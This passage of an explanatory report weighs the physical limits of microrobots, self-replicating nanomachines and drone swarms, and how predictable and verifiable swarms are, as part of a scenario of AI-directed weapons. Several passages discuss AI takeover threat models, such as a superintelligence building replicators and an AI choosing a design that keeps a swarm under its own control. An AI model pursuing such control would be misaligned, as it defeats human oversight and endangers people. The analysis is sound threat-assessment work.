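A machine 100 nanometres long would be about 1/3,400 the length of the Penn and Michigan robot. The table gives rough calculations for such a machine in water at room temperature, assuming it keeps the robot's proportions.

| | Penn and Michigan robot | Same shape, 100 nm long |
|---|---|---|
| Power from the same light | 75 nanowatts | About 6 millionths of a nanowatt |
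| Random drift in one second | About 0.05 micrometres, far less than its length | About 3 micrometres, or 30 times its length |
| Time for random collisions to change its heading | Months | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| Waves for which it is a quarter-wavelength long | Radio at about 220 gigahertz | Violet light |

The random drift is Brownian motion, caused by collisions with the molecules of the liquid. It affects even machines well above the nanoscale, including the Cornell walker in ASME's *A MICRON-SIZED WALKING ROBOT*. At 100 nanometres, the collisions would turn a machine before it had made any progress in one direction. A machine that small would also have no room for an onboard computer like the Michigan chip, because not even one of the chip's transistors would fit inside.

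Researchers therefore leave electronics out of the smallest robots. *Shape-Shifting Nanorobots Assemble Into Chains, Ribbons, and Swarms on Demand* (Chandrashekar, 2026) summarises a review of micro- and nanorobots that combine magnetism and light. These robots have no room for circuits or a power source, so their abilities come from their materials. In one design, an operator uses an external magnetic field to steer the robot by its magnetic core, and a shell that reacts to light can drive it forward. The operator can also rearrange a whole group by changing the field or the light.

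The operator's equipment produces the pattern in these groups and the robots make no decisions, so they are swarms only in appearance. A magnetic field acts on all the robots in much the same way, which makes it hard to send one left and another right. The field also weakens quickly. Far from the coil, doubling the distance reduces its strength to about an eighth. This confines the robots to a laboratory bench or a hospital machine. Dependence on the field also gives the operator excellent control, because switching it off stops the steering at once.

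DNA machines come closest to being robots at the true nanoscale, and some of them respond to their surroundings without outside control. The sequence of a DNA strand determines what it will bind to, so a machine can change shape when it meets a particular molecule. However, the designer fixes that response in advance, and nobody can send the machine new instructions later. Other DNA machines depend on outside control, such as the 25-nanometre DNA arm that researchers in Munich swung with electric fields in 2018. Both kinds need a suitable liquid to work in. A general AI might be very good at designing such machines, but it could hardly direct them once they were released.

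### Insect-sized fliers

At a few centimetres, most of these problems are much milder. Wings work well, as insects show, and an antenna for ordinary radio fits on the body. A flier of this size could receive orders from a distance and report back, which the microrobots cannot do.

Endurance is still poor and tends to fall as machines shrink. The Black Hornet 4 can fly for half an hour, but AeroVironment's DARPA-funded, 19-gram Nano Hummingbird hovered for only eight minutes in 2011, and the Chinese flapping-wing flier manages about four. Very small motors tend to waste more of their energy. Some lightweight actuators need hundreds of volts, and ASME considers such voltages effectively unusable in an autonomous microrobot.

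Sensors and computers add weight too. In many laboratory experiments, cameras around the room track an insect-sized flier while a computer elsewhere calculates how to keep it stable. In November 2026, MIT announced a flier that carries its own sensors and computers. It can fly quickly and precisely without the laboratory's tracking system, according to *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* (Zewe, 2026). This removes one of the main differences between a laboratory flier and a usable one, but does not by itself make its flights longer.

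The mosquito-like military machine that the same Chinese university showed in 2025 probably had almost no useful endurance. The Black Hornet, which soldiers use, is far larger than an insect.

In four minutes at 3 metres per second, a flier would cover about 700 metres in still air, with no energy left to return. Against a headwind of 3 metres per second, a light breeze, it would make no progress.

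### Which sizes could become weapons

Laboratory demonstrations leave out most of what would matter outdoors. Lassiter and colleagues recorded their robots swimming in plastic dishes of very dilute hydrogen peroxide for about half an hour at a time. They first checked that each robot's default routine worked, and manufacturing had already eliminated up to half of the robots. This is a sensible way to measure swimming speed, but it cannot show how many robots in a large release would work. Similarly, hovering tests in still air reveal little about how a flier would cope with gusts, rain, dust, cold batteries or people trying to stop it.

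The Penn and Michigan robot showed that a computer can fit into a body barely visible to the naked eye. Better engineering could overcome some of the robot's present limits, perhaps quickly if AI does the designing. Others are much harder to overcome. Even if the robot moved ten times faster, a gentle breeze would still be at least 20,000 times faster than the robot.

Hand-sized drones are clearly feasible as weapons, and larger ones are already used in combat. The smallest fliers that could plausibly become weapons in the next several years measure a few centimetres and weigh about a gram. They would probably be useful first as scouts, indoors or over short distances in calm weather. Fliers smaller than a centimetre need a light, long-lasting power source that engineers have not yet demonstrated.

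Microrobots and nanoscale machines are not plausible as directed weapons in open air any time soon. Tiny wasps called fairyflies are as small as the Penn and Michigan robot and can fly, but wind largely determines where they go. Artificial machines of that size could drift in the same way, and then neither a person nor an AI could choose their destination. If such machines could copy themselves, there might be far more of them, but each would be just as slow and as hard to send orders to.

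## Self-replication and molecular manufacturing

A machine the size of a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so a tonne of such machines would contain a billion billion of them. A factory that built a million every second would need more than 30,000 years to make that many. Ordinary factories can supply larger machines. At the cent apiece that Lassiter and colleagues expect, a tonne of the Penn and Michigan robots would cost a little over a billion dollars. Chemists can also make simple nanoscale objects in bulk, and a milligram of folded-DNA shapes contains roughly a hundred trillion of them. But no existing process makes complex molecular machines in anything like these numbers. The extreme form of the scenario therefore depends on machines that copy themselves, or on factories that build with atomic precision and can also build more factories.

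### Sixty doublings

If one machine and all its descendants copy themselves once every T hours, there are 2^(t/T) machines after t hours. Their total mass grows from one picogram to one tonne, a factor of 10^18, in about 60 doublings. This takes two and a half days if each doubling takes an hour, or two months if each takes a day.

Most of the mass appears in the last few doublings. After 30 of the 60 doublings, the whole population weighs about a milligram. It reaches a kilogram after 50 and a tonne after 60, so for most of that time there would be very little to notice.

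The formula for exponential growth has no upper limit. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular manufacturing, imagined a replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds in a bottle of chemicals. Its descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals did not run out long before. Living microbes, the only self-replicating machines of this size that exist, face the same constraint. The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes, but only while they have the right food and conditions.

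### Energy, materials and errors

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas made the first detailed calculation of the limits on the growth of self-replicating machines in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" means consuming the ecosystem, and Freitas considered machines that use living things as both fuel and raw material. If each machine copied itself every 100 seconds and nothing else limited growth, the descendants of a single machine could convert the world's living matter into more machines in a little over two hours.

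Self-replicating machines could not keep doubling every hour for long, because building them would release too much heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules of heat, as much as burning three litres of petrol. At one doubling an hour, growing from half a tonne to a tonne would release heat at a rate of 14 megawatts. Twenty doublings later, the rate would be about 15 terawatts, not far below humanity's total energy use. Fourteen doublings after that, the machines would give off more heat than the Earth receives from the Sun.

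The machines also need food within reach. Those in the middle of a patch soon use up what is around them, so only those at the edge keep multiplying, and growth becomes much slower than exponential. Machines that drift with the wind would take about a month to spread around the world from one place.

Scarce ingredients could also slow copying. The designs that Freitas examined were 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, whereas the human body is 0.2 per cent sulphur. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long, or more than three months instead of two and a half days. A better design might need less sulphur, so this limit is less firm than the one on energy.

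Copying errors also slow growth. Freitas's smallest replicator has about 70 million atoms. If it misplaced one atom in a million, each copy would contain about 70 mistakes. If it misplaced one in a billion, about 7 per cent of copies would contain at least one mistake. Many mistakes might be harmless, but if only half the copies worked, reaching a tonne would take about 103 rounds of copying instead of 60. Working faster produces heat, which makes errors more likely. In Freitas's example, a tiny force sensor gives a wrong reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature and 3 per cent at about 230 °C.

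In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) expected a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies. If the average machine fails before it has made one working copy, the population dies out.

### Speed against heat

Freitas's main result is that machines consuming the biosphere can be fast or hard to detect, but not both. The Earth's surface would have to radiate their heat as well as the heat it gets from sunlight, and it can radiate more only by getting hotter. The shortest possible time for the final doubling is

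t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

where E is the heat released during that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, ε is how well the surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T is the surface temperature and P is the power arriving as sunlight. The table converts some of Freitas's results into everyday units.

| Rise in the Earth's mean temperature | Final doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
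|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 39 °C | 6 to 7 weeks | About an hour |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas wrote that in the 4 °C case the process would take about 20 months to finish. By the paper's own figures, the last doubling alone takes that long. The earlier doublings that heat slows down take about as long again, so the total is more than three years. The longer timescale strengthens Freitas's conclusion that vigilant monitoring would give early warning. Freitas recommended constant infrared surveillance by satellite and an immediate moratorium on building self-replicating hardware that forages for itself.

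The conclusion depends heavily on the energy figure. Drexler thought nearly reversible chemistry might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would make everything a thousand times faster. Freitas replied that no known design could do this, and that early molecular machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than natural enzymes.

The heat limit also protects the biosphere better than it protects a city. In Freitas's example with a 19 °C rise, heat does not begin to slow the machines until they weigh about 50 million tonnes, and a weapon would need far less mass than that. A tonne of machines doubling every hour gives off 14 megawatts. A satellite built to spot fires could probably detect that heat if it came from one place, but if the machines were spread over 100 square kilometres, the heat would add only 0.14 watts per square metre, a tiny fraction of sunlight.

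Early detection looks least effective against what Freitas called "gray dust", airborne machines that run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. Freitas calculated that they could block sunlight worldwide in two days, not counting the time needed to spread around the world. Full darkness would follow three and a half hours after a measurable 1 per cent dimming. A monitor able to detect a hundred-millionth of the final amount of dust would extend the warning to about 14 hours. The machines would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which Freitas considered very difficult.

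*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes these figures. It rejects the dust calculation's assumption that a single radiation strike would disable a machine, and suggests that replicators might consume the biosphere in three hours to thirty days. But consumption is so slow in the biosphere calculation because of the heat limit, which radiation damage doesn't affect. To consume the biosphere in even thirty days, the machines would have to be much more efficient than Freitas assumed or heat the planet enormously.

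Freitas faced other objections within weeks of publication. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether the heat would hold the machines back. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, endorsed a complaint by the programmer Hal Finney that Freitas matched very advanced defensive machines against attackers less efficient than green plants. Bradbury (2000), in the same discussion, answered that existing sensors could already detect very small hot spots. That reply works for detection, which needs no nanotechnology, but not for stopping the machines, because Freitas relied on defensive nanorobots that don't exist either.

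### From grey goo to nanofactories

*Engines of Creation* also gave the danger its popular name, "gray goo". Drexler used the term in passing, to warn that some accidents with replicators would be too harmful to risk. By 2004 Drexler regretted coining it, because the fear it aroused had hindered research on nanotechnology that involved no self-replication. That year Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would have no reason to build free-roaming replicators, because these would be needlessly complicated and inefficient.

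Drexler's alternative was the nanofactory, a desktop machine in which fixed devices assemble molecules into small parts and then into larger ones. It would need a supply of power and prepared materials, so it could not spread on its own. But it could build more nanofactories, so their number could still double repeatedly, as the scenario requires. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that Drexler's proposal no longer included a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

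This makes an accident much less likely but does little to stop somebody from building replicators on purpose. Freitas considered replicators with a broadcast architecture inherently safe, because the machines carry no complete instructions and can copy themselves only while an outside computer sends them instructions. An AI directing a swarm might well choose this design to keep the swarm under its control. People could then stop the copying only by reaching the transmitter or jamming it.

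Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, debated in letters whether anyone can build a nanofactory. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Nanotechnology*. Smalley had argued that a machine placing atoms one by one would need too many "fingers" to fit into so small a space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that an assembler would not need such fingers because it would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms within each molecule would hold one another in place.

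Smalley pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that living things cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. He asked what chemistry the assembler would use if it worked without water. Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Instead, conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together in the right orientation and keep them away from everything else, which would prevent most unwanted reactions.

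Smalley was unconvinced because pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction. The right one requires many atoms to move in the right way at once. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

Smalley overstated the need for water. Chemists routinely run controlled reactions without it, and some enzymes work in organic solvents. In a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that water is essential. The better question was how long Smalley's list was, and only experiments could answer it.

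### What laboratories have managed

Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle led the most direct attempt, the Nanofactory Collaboration, from the early 2000s. They hoped to assemble complex structures and run many assemblers in parallel by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Their method was mechanosynthesis, which uses mechanical force to bring molecules together at chosen positions.

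Nearly all their published work was theory and simulation. In one study they simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to hold the pair by a chemical bond and then break that bond without pulling the pair off the surface. The better of two versions failed four times out of five, though it was reliable in a later, more detailed simulation.

The project's only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are extremely hard to image atom by atom, so the team could not have told whether an attempt had worked. It switched to silicon and used the tip of a microscope to flip a tiny surface structure back and forth. The collaboration faded in the early 2010s without placing even a few carbon atoms on diamond.

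Other laboratories have demonstrated parts of the process. In 1990, IBM researchers arranged xenon atoms to spell the company's initials, and a British team later built a molecular arm that moves a cargo molecule from one site to another when the acidity changes. A replicator would have to place millions of atoms or molecules correctly, gather its own materials and power itself.

A few private companies are still pursuing mechanosynthesis, and less than a year of work by one experimental team is weak evidence that it is impossible. That work does show how far the field fell short of its plans. According to a comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler predicted in 1995 that full molecular assemblers would exist by 2026. A computational physicist who reviewed the research in 2023 guessed that they were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all.

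### Starting from living cells

Yudkowsky has often used "diamondoid bacteria", tiny replicators with bodies as strong as diamond, to illustrate what a superintelligence might build. The failed work on diamond did not change his mind, because the AI in his scenario would begin with proteins rather than diamond, use them to make sturdier tools, and use those to make better ones. Drexler had also proposed starting with molecular machines that work in liquid.

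The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website describes algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and says many kinds copy themselves in less than a day. Their ribosomes build a huge variety of proteins from coded instructions. It argues that evolution can improve algae only through small changes that are immediately useful, whereas an engineer can plan a machine that does nothing until it is finished. Yudkowsky also argues that cells are far weaker than they could be. In an answer quoted in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, he compares them to steel beams joined with sticky tape, because the structure is only as strong as the tape.

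Critics reply that weak bonds are often an advantage. A machine that builds things has to grip parts, let go of them and correct mistakes, and strong bonds make all three harder. The simulated carbon tool had this difficulty.

Some sceptics go further and argue that a tiny replicator better than a living cell is close to impossible. A machine that makes its own fuel and parts from whatever is around it needs selective catalysts, which must flex to work. At room temperature, flexible molecules shake too violently for a rigid arm to place atoms accurately. Loose parts would stick together without liquid inside the machine, but adding liquid would let stray molecules jam the mechanism. The sceptics conclude that an engineer who solved these problems would end up with an ordinary cell attached to a machine it didn't need.

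Defenders answer that each of these objections assumes the rest of the design stays the same. A machine powered by electricity, for example, would not need molecules to carry energy inside it. A dry factory could be worth building even if it copied itself more slowly than bacteria, because it could make things that cells cannot. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues more generally that there are too many possible designs for anyone to rule them all out.

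That argument makes a proof of impossibility unlikely, but it gives no reason to expect a working design soon. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves in suitable surroundings, but not that a machine could be much tougher than a cell, feed on almost anything and still respond to remote commands. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves left atomically precise manufacturing out of their book's takeover story.

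### What AI changes

AI has already made the first step of Yudkowsky's route, protein design, much easier. Newer programs do the reverse of AlphaFold, starting with a desired shape and designing a protein that should fold into it. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on such design. In 2022 his team reported designed proteins that assembled themselves into axles and rings. The parts could sit at different angles but had no motor to turn them. In 2025 the team reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a reaction in several steps.

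These are components, and making them still requires living cells or laboratory equipment. A replicator would have to make all its own parts, assemble them and supply them with energy. Researchers also have to make and test their designs, many of which fail.

Simulation reduces the testing but cannot replace it. Exact quantum calculations are too slow for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations, and even those can take a supercomputer days or weeks. Laboratory work adds its own delays, such as preparing samples, waiting for equipment and finding out why an experiment failed. Moriarty's team lost ten months to an imaging problem that the simulations of carbon tools had not addressed.

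According to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the testing phase should be fairly short, because a superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times faster than people and learn more from each experiment. If the physicist's 60-year estimate is right and experiments account for a third of that time, the work would still take 20 years even if thinking were instant. An AI that needed only a tenth as many experiments, or could run ten times as many at once, would finish in two years. Running more experiments at once would require someone to build the automated laboratories first.

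## How far the behaviour of a swarm can be predicted

Anyone about to release a swarm of thousands of machines would want to know where a particular machine will go, what the swarm will do on average, and whether they can rule out a rare harmful outcome. Some of these questions can be much harder to answer than others. A physicist can't predict where one air molecule in a tyre will be in a second's time, but can calculate the pressure accurately. Knowing the pressure isn't enough to tell whether the rubber has a weak spot. For weapons, rare outcomes matter most, because a swarm that behaves well in 999 missions out of 1,000 could still kill a great many people in the other one.

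Numbers alone do not make a group hard to predict. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that engineers tend to call a drone light show a swarm, while biologists and psychologists firmly disagree. The engineers look at the result, such as 400 drones forming a bird, and the scientists look at how the pattern arises. The scientists' distinction is the useful one for prediction. In a typical light show, a computer plans every drone's path beforehand, so all three questions have easy answers, whereas a flock of starlings has no such plan. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) point out that designers often struggle to predict what a swarm will do from the robots' control programs, and must also make sure that, besides doing its task, the swarm does nothing undesirable.

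### Flocking and the sudden loss of order

The best-known local rules come from Boids, a flocking program that Craig Reynolds published in 1987 for computer animation. The simulated birds form a convincing flock because each one steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the speed and direction of those nearby, and moves towards the middle of the local group.

In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, kept only the matching of directions. Their particles all move at the same constant speed on a flat surface. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of all particles within a radius r, including itself, and adds a random error:

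θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

Here θ is the particle's direction, the brackets stand for the local average, and Δθ is a random angle between −η/2 and η/2, where the noise level η can range from zero to a full circle. To measure order, Vicsek and colleagues averaged the velocities of all the particles and divided the length of the result by the speed they all share. This gives about 0 when the particles move in random directions and 1 when they all move the same way.

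When the noise is high or the density is low, the particles have no common direction. When the noise falls or the density rises past a threshold, the whole population starts moving together. This can happen even when the noise is large. At a density of little more than one particle per circle of radius r, Vicsek and colleagues estimated the critical noise at 2.9 radians, which means random errors of up to 83 degrees either way.

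The model therefore predicts average behaviour well, namely whether the particles will align, but not which way they will go, because the common direction arises by chance. In a swarm of weapons, chance could decide which town they fly towards.

Physicists have argued about how abrupt the change is. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that order grows continuously from zero as noise falls below a critical level, in proportion to the distance below that level raised to the power 0.45. Baglietto, Albano and Candia (2012), in *Criticality and the Onset of Ordering in the Standard Vicsek Model*, also described a continuous change. According to *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018), however, other work has shown a jump, more like a gas condensing into a liquid. Even the continuous version is steep. If the formula held all the way down to zero noise, reducing the noise to 1% below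 the critical level would produce about an eighth of full alignment.

When a swarm's behaviour changes steeply at a threshold, tests on one side are a poor guide to its behaviour on the other. A swarm that passes every trial in calm weather with all its machines working could still lose its formation after a modest change in conditions, because rain on the sensors adds noise and losses reduce the swarm's density.

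If the change between scattered and aligned movement is a true jump, the swarm's history can matter too. A swarm that starts out aligned may stay aligned at a noise level at which a scattered one would never align, an effect physicists call hysteresis. Testers would therefore have to test each set of conditions with swarms that start aligned and swarms that start scattered.

Results also vary most near the point of failure, where testers most need them to be consistent. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Identifying Phase Transitions* describes a sharp peak in the model's fluctuations at the critical noise level. Near this threshold, Vicsek and colleagues found statistical errors of around 5% over five runs, even with 4,000 to 10,000 particles. If testers ran the same number of trials at every setting, their results would be least reliable close to failure.

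### How long a flock takes to settle

Prediction can be difficult even without random noise. In *The Convergence of Bird Flocking* (2009), the Princeton computer scientist Bernard Chazelle studied a model flock with no noise. Two birds are linked when they are within a fixed distance of each other, and each bird repeatedly shifts its velocity towards the average of the birds it is linked to. Chazelle added a small rule that stops links from breaking over microscopic changes. With this rule, the flock always reaches a state in which every bird keeps a fixed direction and the network of links stops changing. Without it, some groups alternate forever between one flock and two.

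Settling can take an extremely long time. The birds' directions become essentially fixed within a number of steps at most exponential in a power of the number of birds. The network can take far longer to settle, up to a tower of exponentials. In a tower of twos, each number is 2 raised to the power of the previous one. The first four numbers are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth has 19,729 digits.

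Chazelle proved that some starting arrangements of n birds need more steps to settle than a tower of twos (2 raised to the power 2, and so on) of height log₂(n/2). The height grows only with the logarithm of the number of birds. The proof assumes a large flock, but if the formula applied to 64 birds, the tower would have five levels, which is already an impractically large number of steps. The delay arises because two flocks on almost parallel courses can take an enormous time to meet.

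These are worst cases, and Chazelle wrote that nothing about real birds can be concluded from them. Drones would run out of power long before these cases mattered. But a proof that a swarm eventually settles doesn't help somebody who needs to know what it will do in the next half hour, and an hour of steady flight doesn't prove that the swarm has finished changing.

The flocking proof also requires every link to work both ways. Real machines may not meet this condition, because a drone with a forward-facing camera can follow another that can't see it. Russia's V2U drones probably have one-way links, because each watches the drone ahead to keep its place in the queue.

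In *The Dynamics of Influence Systems* (2012), Chazelle modelled agents that do nothing but move to a weighted average of their neighbours' positions. Links could be one-way, and each agent could have its own rule for choosing its neighbours. If all links are two-way, such a system almost surely comes to rest after a tiny random adjustment to its rules, but with one-way links four agents are enough for chaos. Two of them close in on the same point from opposite sides, and the order in which they move determines where a third one goes. To predict the third agent's position t steps ahead, an observer must know the starting positions to roughly t binary digits. A forecast 100 steps ahead would require measurements accurate to about one part in 10³⁰.

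Chazelle also showed that nine agents can imitate any computer program. Some questions about what programs will eventually do are undecidable, which means that no method can answer them correctly in every case. Some questions about what these nine agents will eventually do are therefore undecidable too, even with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power.

Such behaviour requires very finely tuned rules. Chazelle proved that it almost surely disappears if the agents ignore microscopic disagreements and a tiny random change shifts the thresholds in their rules once at the start. The system then approaches a repeating cycle, which can be very long. One of Chazelle's examples with n agents repeats only after 2ⁿ⁻² steps. With 50 agents taking one step a second, that would take about 9 million years, so people would have no practical way to discover the cycle by watching.

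### Checking every possible state

Engineers who need to rule out a particular behaviour can use model checking, in which software explores every state that a simplified model of the swarm can reach, whereas ordinary simulation samples the possibilities. If the model can produce that behaviour, the software gives an example of how.

A swarm's behaviour is hard to predict because the swarm has so many possible states. If each robot can be in any of 10 states, 100 robots have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When the robots are identical, an engineer can just count how many are in each state, which leaves about 4 trillion combinations. For 1,000 robots, the same method reduces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states to about 3 × 10²¹. However, the model no longer distinguishes one robot from another. It also omits their positions, unless the engineer includes position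 in each robot's state, which brings back many of the combinations.

More realistic models quickly become too large to check. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that checking a model close to the robots' actual software was feasible only for fewer than four robots. These models also leave out continuous movement, which a full model of a flying machine would need.

Another approach is to prove properties of swarms of every size at once. The general problem is undecidable, so no method can do this for all swarms, but it is possible for restricted kinds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, treat a behaviour as emergent if it appears in every swarm above some size. Their method follows a few robots individually and, for the rest, records only which states at least one robot occupies. It then calculates how many robots are enough to produce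 every relevant behaviour and checks a single swarm of that size. If the property holds there, it holds for all larger swarms.

They tried the method on Beta, a set of rules meant to gather robots into a group, in a simplified world of 25 squares. The calculated size was 16, and the check failed, so no swarm of 16 or more robots following these rules is guaranteed to gather into a stable cluster. Simulation could not have established this, because nobody can simulate infinitely many swarm sizes.

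Adding robots can also make a swarm fail. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a hypothetical example in which ten flying robots hold a formation until an eleventh joins. An army could miss such a failure by testing only small groups, or miss the effect of losses by testing only the full swarm.

Later methods account for chance and faults. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) presents a procedure that can prove that the probability of an event stays below a chosen limit for any number of robots, though it leaves some cases undecided. Rare harmful outcomes call for this kind of guarantee. *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio) adds faulty behaviour to the model, again without fixing the number of machines in advance.

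### From models to real robots

A proof applies only to the property somebody chose to check. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, therefore begin with the choice of requirements. AERoS is a process for building a safety case, a documented argument that a swarm is safe enough to use. Its authors developed it because existing robot standards cover individual machines but not hazards that arise from their interaction. It has six stages:

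1. Define the swarm's task, its surroundings and the hazards.
2. Turn the hazards into measurable limits.
3. Specify the data and the test environments.
4. Design rules for the individual robots that should produce the wanted group behaviour.
5. Check the resulting behaviour against the limits.
6. Put the swarm into its real setting and test it again.

Designers go back to earlier stages when they find problems. The worked example is a cloakroom where robots store and fetch coats. Without faults, the swarm must have fewer than one collision a day at speeds above half a metre per second. If a tenth of the robots lose all communication, the number of such collisions must rise by less than 0.1%. The share of robots standing still outside the delivery area must always be below 10%.

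Other limits show how much a cloakroom differs from a battlefield. Each trained person should monitor 5 to 20 robots, so 10,000 machines would need 500 to 2,000 people, and experiments with human operators have to show whether even this ratio is workable. The swarm is allowed to operate only where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are, and civilians in a war would not have such devices.

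In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) then checked some of these requirements. Five robots searched a square arena 3.7 metres wide for three coat carriers. The robots had to stay out of a zone in front of a fire exit. The team ran 1,000 simple simulations and 10 detailed ones, used the data to build models for a model checker, and then ran five trials with real robots. Each simulation or trial lasted 200 seconds.

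Every method showed that the robots broke the fire-exit rule. A robot was in the forbidden zone at 14 of 200 time points in the model from the simple simulations, and at 46 of 200 in the model from the detailed ones. In the real trials, robots were there for an average of 73 seconds, and two or more were in the surrounding buffer zone for an average of 44 seconds, compared with 11 in the detailed simulations. Five trials are too few to measure the gap precisely, and the cameras sometimes lost track of robots underneath carriers, but here the simulations made the swarm look safer than it was.

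This failure was easy to find. The robots moved at random and could not recognise the exit, so the team proposed marking it with a radio beacon. The models would be less suitable for finding a rare failure, because they used averages over all the simulated runs. A model checker can explore every state of such a model and still miss a failure that happened in one run out of 1,000.

Direct testing for rare failures takes many trials. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Five trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates above 45%, at the same level of confidence.

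Drones can check for possible collisions as they fly, so not everything has to be proved in advance. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes an outdoor test of this method with eight drones. Each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts it to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones take avoiding action. Each check takes about half a second, mostly because of the radio. The boxes are deliberately too large, which adds safety but can cause false alarms. In one example, a calculation limited to 1 millisecond predicted a possible collision, but one allowed 50 milliseconds did not.

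The team made 140 individual drone flights, including six flights of the full eight-drone swarm, which avoided all collisions. Six swarm flights are too few to show that collisions are rare, but outdoor evidence of any kind is scarce. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on swarms and similar systems and found that 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% used more than three drones outdoors.

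Their method also requires every drone to report where it might go. An enemy could jam those messages, and each added drone uses more of the shared radio capacity. The Penn and Michigan microrobot could not use a similar method. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) describes extending safety guarantees from single drones to swarms as an open challenge, because avoiding one another, keeping formation and responding to hazards all interact.

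### When large numbers help

In some respects a large swarm is easier to predict than a small one. Suppose each of 10,000 machines makes an error with probability 0.5. If the errors are independent, the share of machines that err has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so it would fall between 49% and 51% in about 95% of missions. A commander could therefore plan for the total number of errors without knowing which machines would make them.

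Independence does most of the work in this argument. Let N be the number of machines, p the probability that each one errs, and r the correlation between the errors of any two. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the machines always err together. The variance of the share that err is

Var = p(1 − p)[(1 − r)/N + r]

Adding more machines shrinks the first term in the square brackets but not the second. The table gives the standard deviation, the square root of this variance, for p = 0.5.

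| Correlation between machines | 100 machines | 10,000 machines | 1 million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.01 | 7 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 17 points | 16 points | 16 points |

With a correlation of 0.1 between the machines, a swarm of 10,000 is about as unpredictable as ten independent machines. Increasing the swarm to a million makes it hardly any more predictable.

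Machines that share software, data or a signal can all fail at once from the same fault, which is called a common-mode failure. A recognition program that mistakes a certain kind of bus for a troop carrier will probably make the same mistake in every drone that uses it. In the scenario, the directing AI is another shared source of error, since one mistaken order could reach the whole swarm.

The variance doesn't fully describe the danger either. Suppose each machine errs only 1% of the time. Errors are independent in nine missions out of ten, but in one mission in ten all the machines meet the same condition and either all err or all get it right. The correlation is again 0.1. All 10,000 machines would then err together in about one mission in 1,000, compared with one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ if errors were always independent. A programme of 100 test missions would have a 90% chance of missing this shared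 failure.

A fault in one machine can cause errors across a swarm because the machines respond to each other. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a robot that kept its whole swarm from moving when its wheels stopped turning but everything else still worked. A completely dead robot might have done less harm, because the others would not have kept responding to it. V2U drones show a similar effect in a weapon when they follow a drone that jumps the queue.

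Engineers can make the robots less likely to fail together by mixing different sensors and separately written programs. This costs more, and programs trained on the same data may still share mistakes. AERoS sets limits for faults in a tenth or half of the robots, but jamming or a bad software update could affect all of them.

### Learning, enemies and real weapons

Machine learning makes proofs harder because people cannot easily inspect the rules a system learns. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends proofs for any number of agents to agents that perceive through a neural network. The paper's network had two layers of four artificial neurons. In the test game, agents lose health by guarding their colony, but all lose more if nobody guards.

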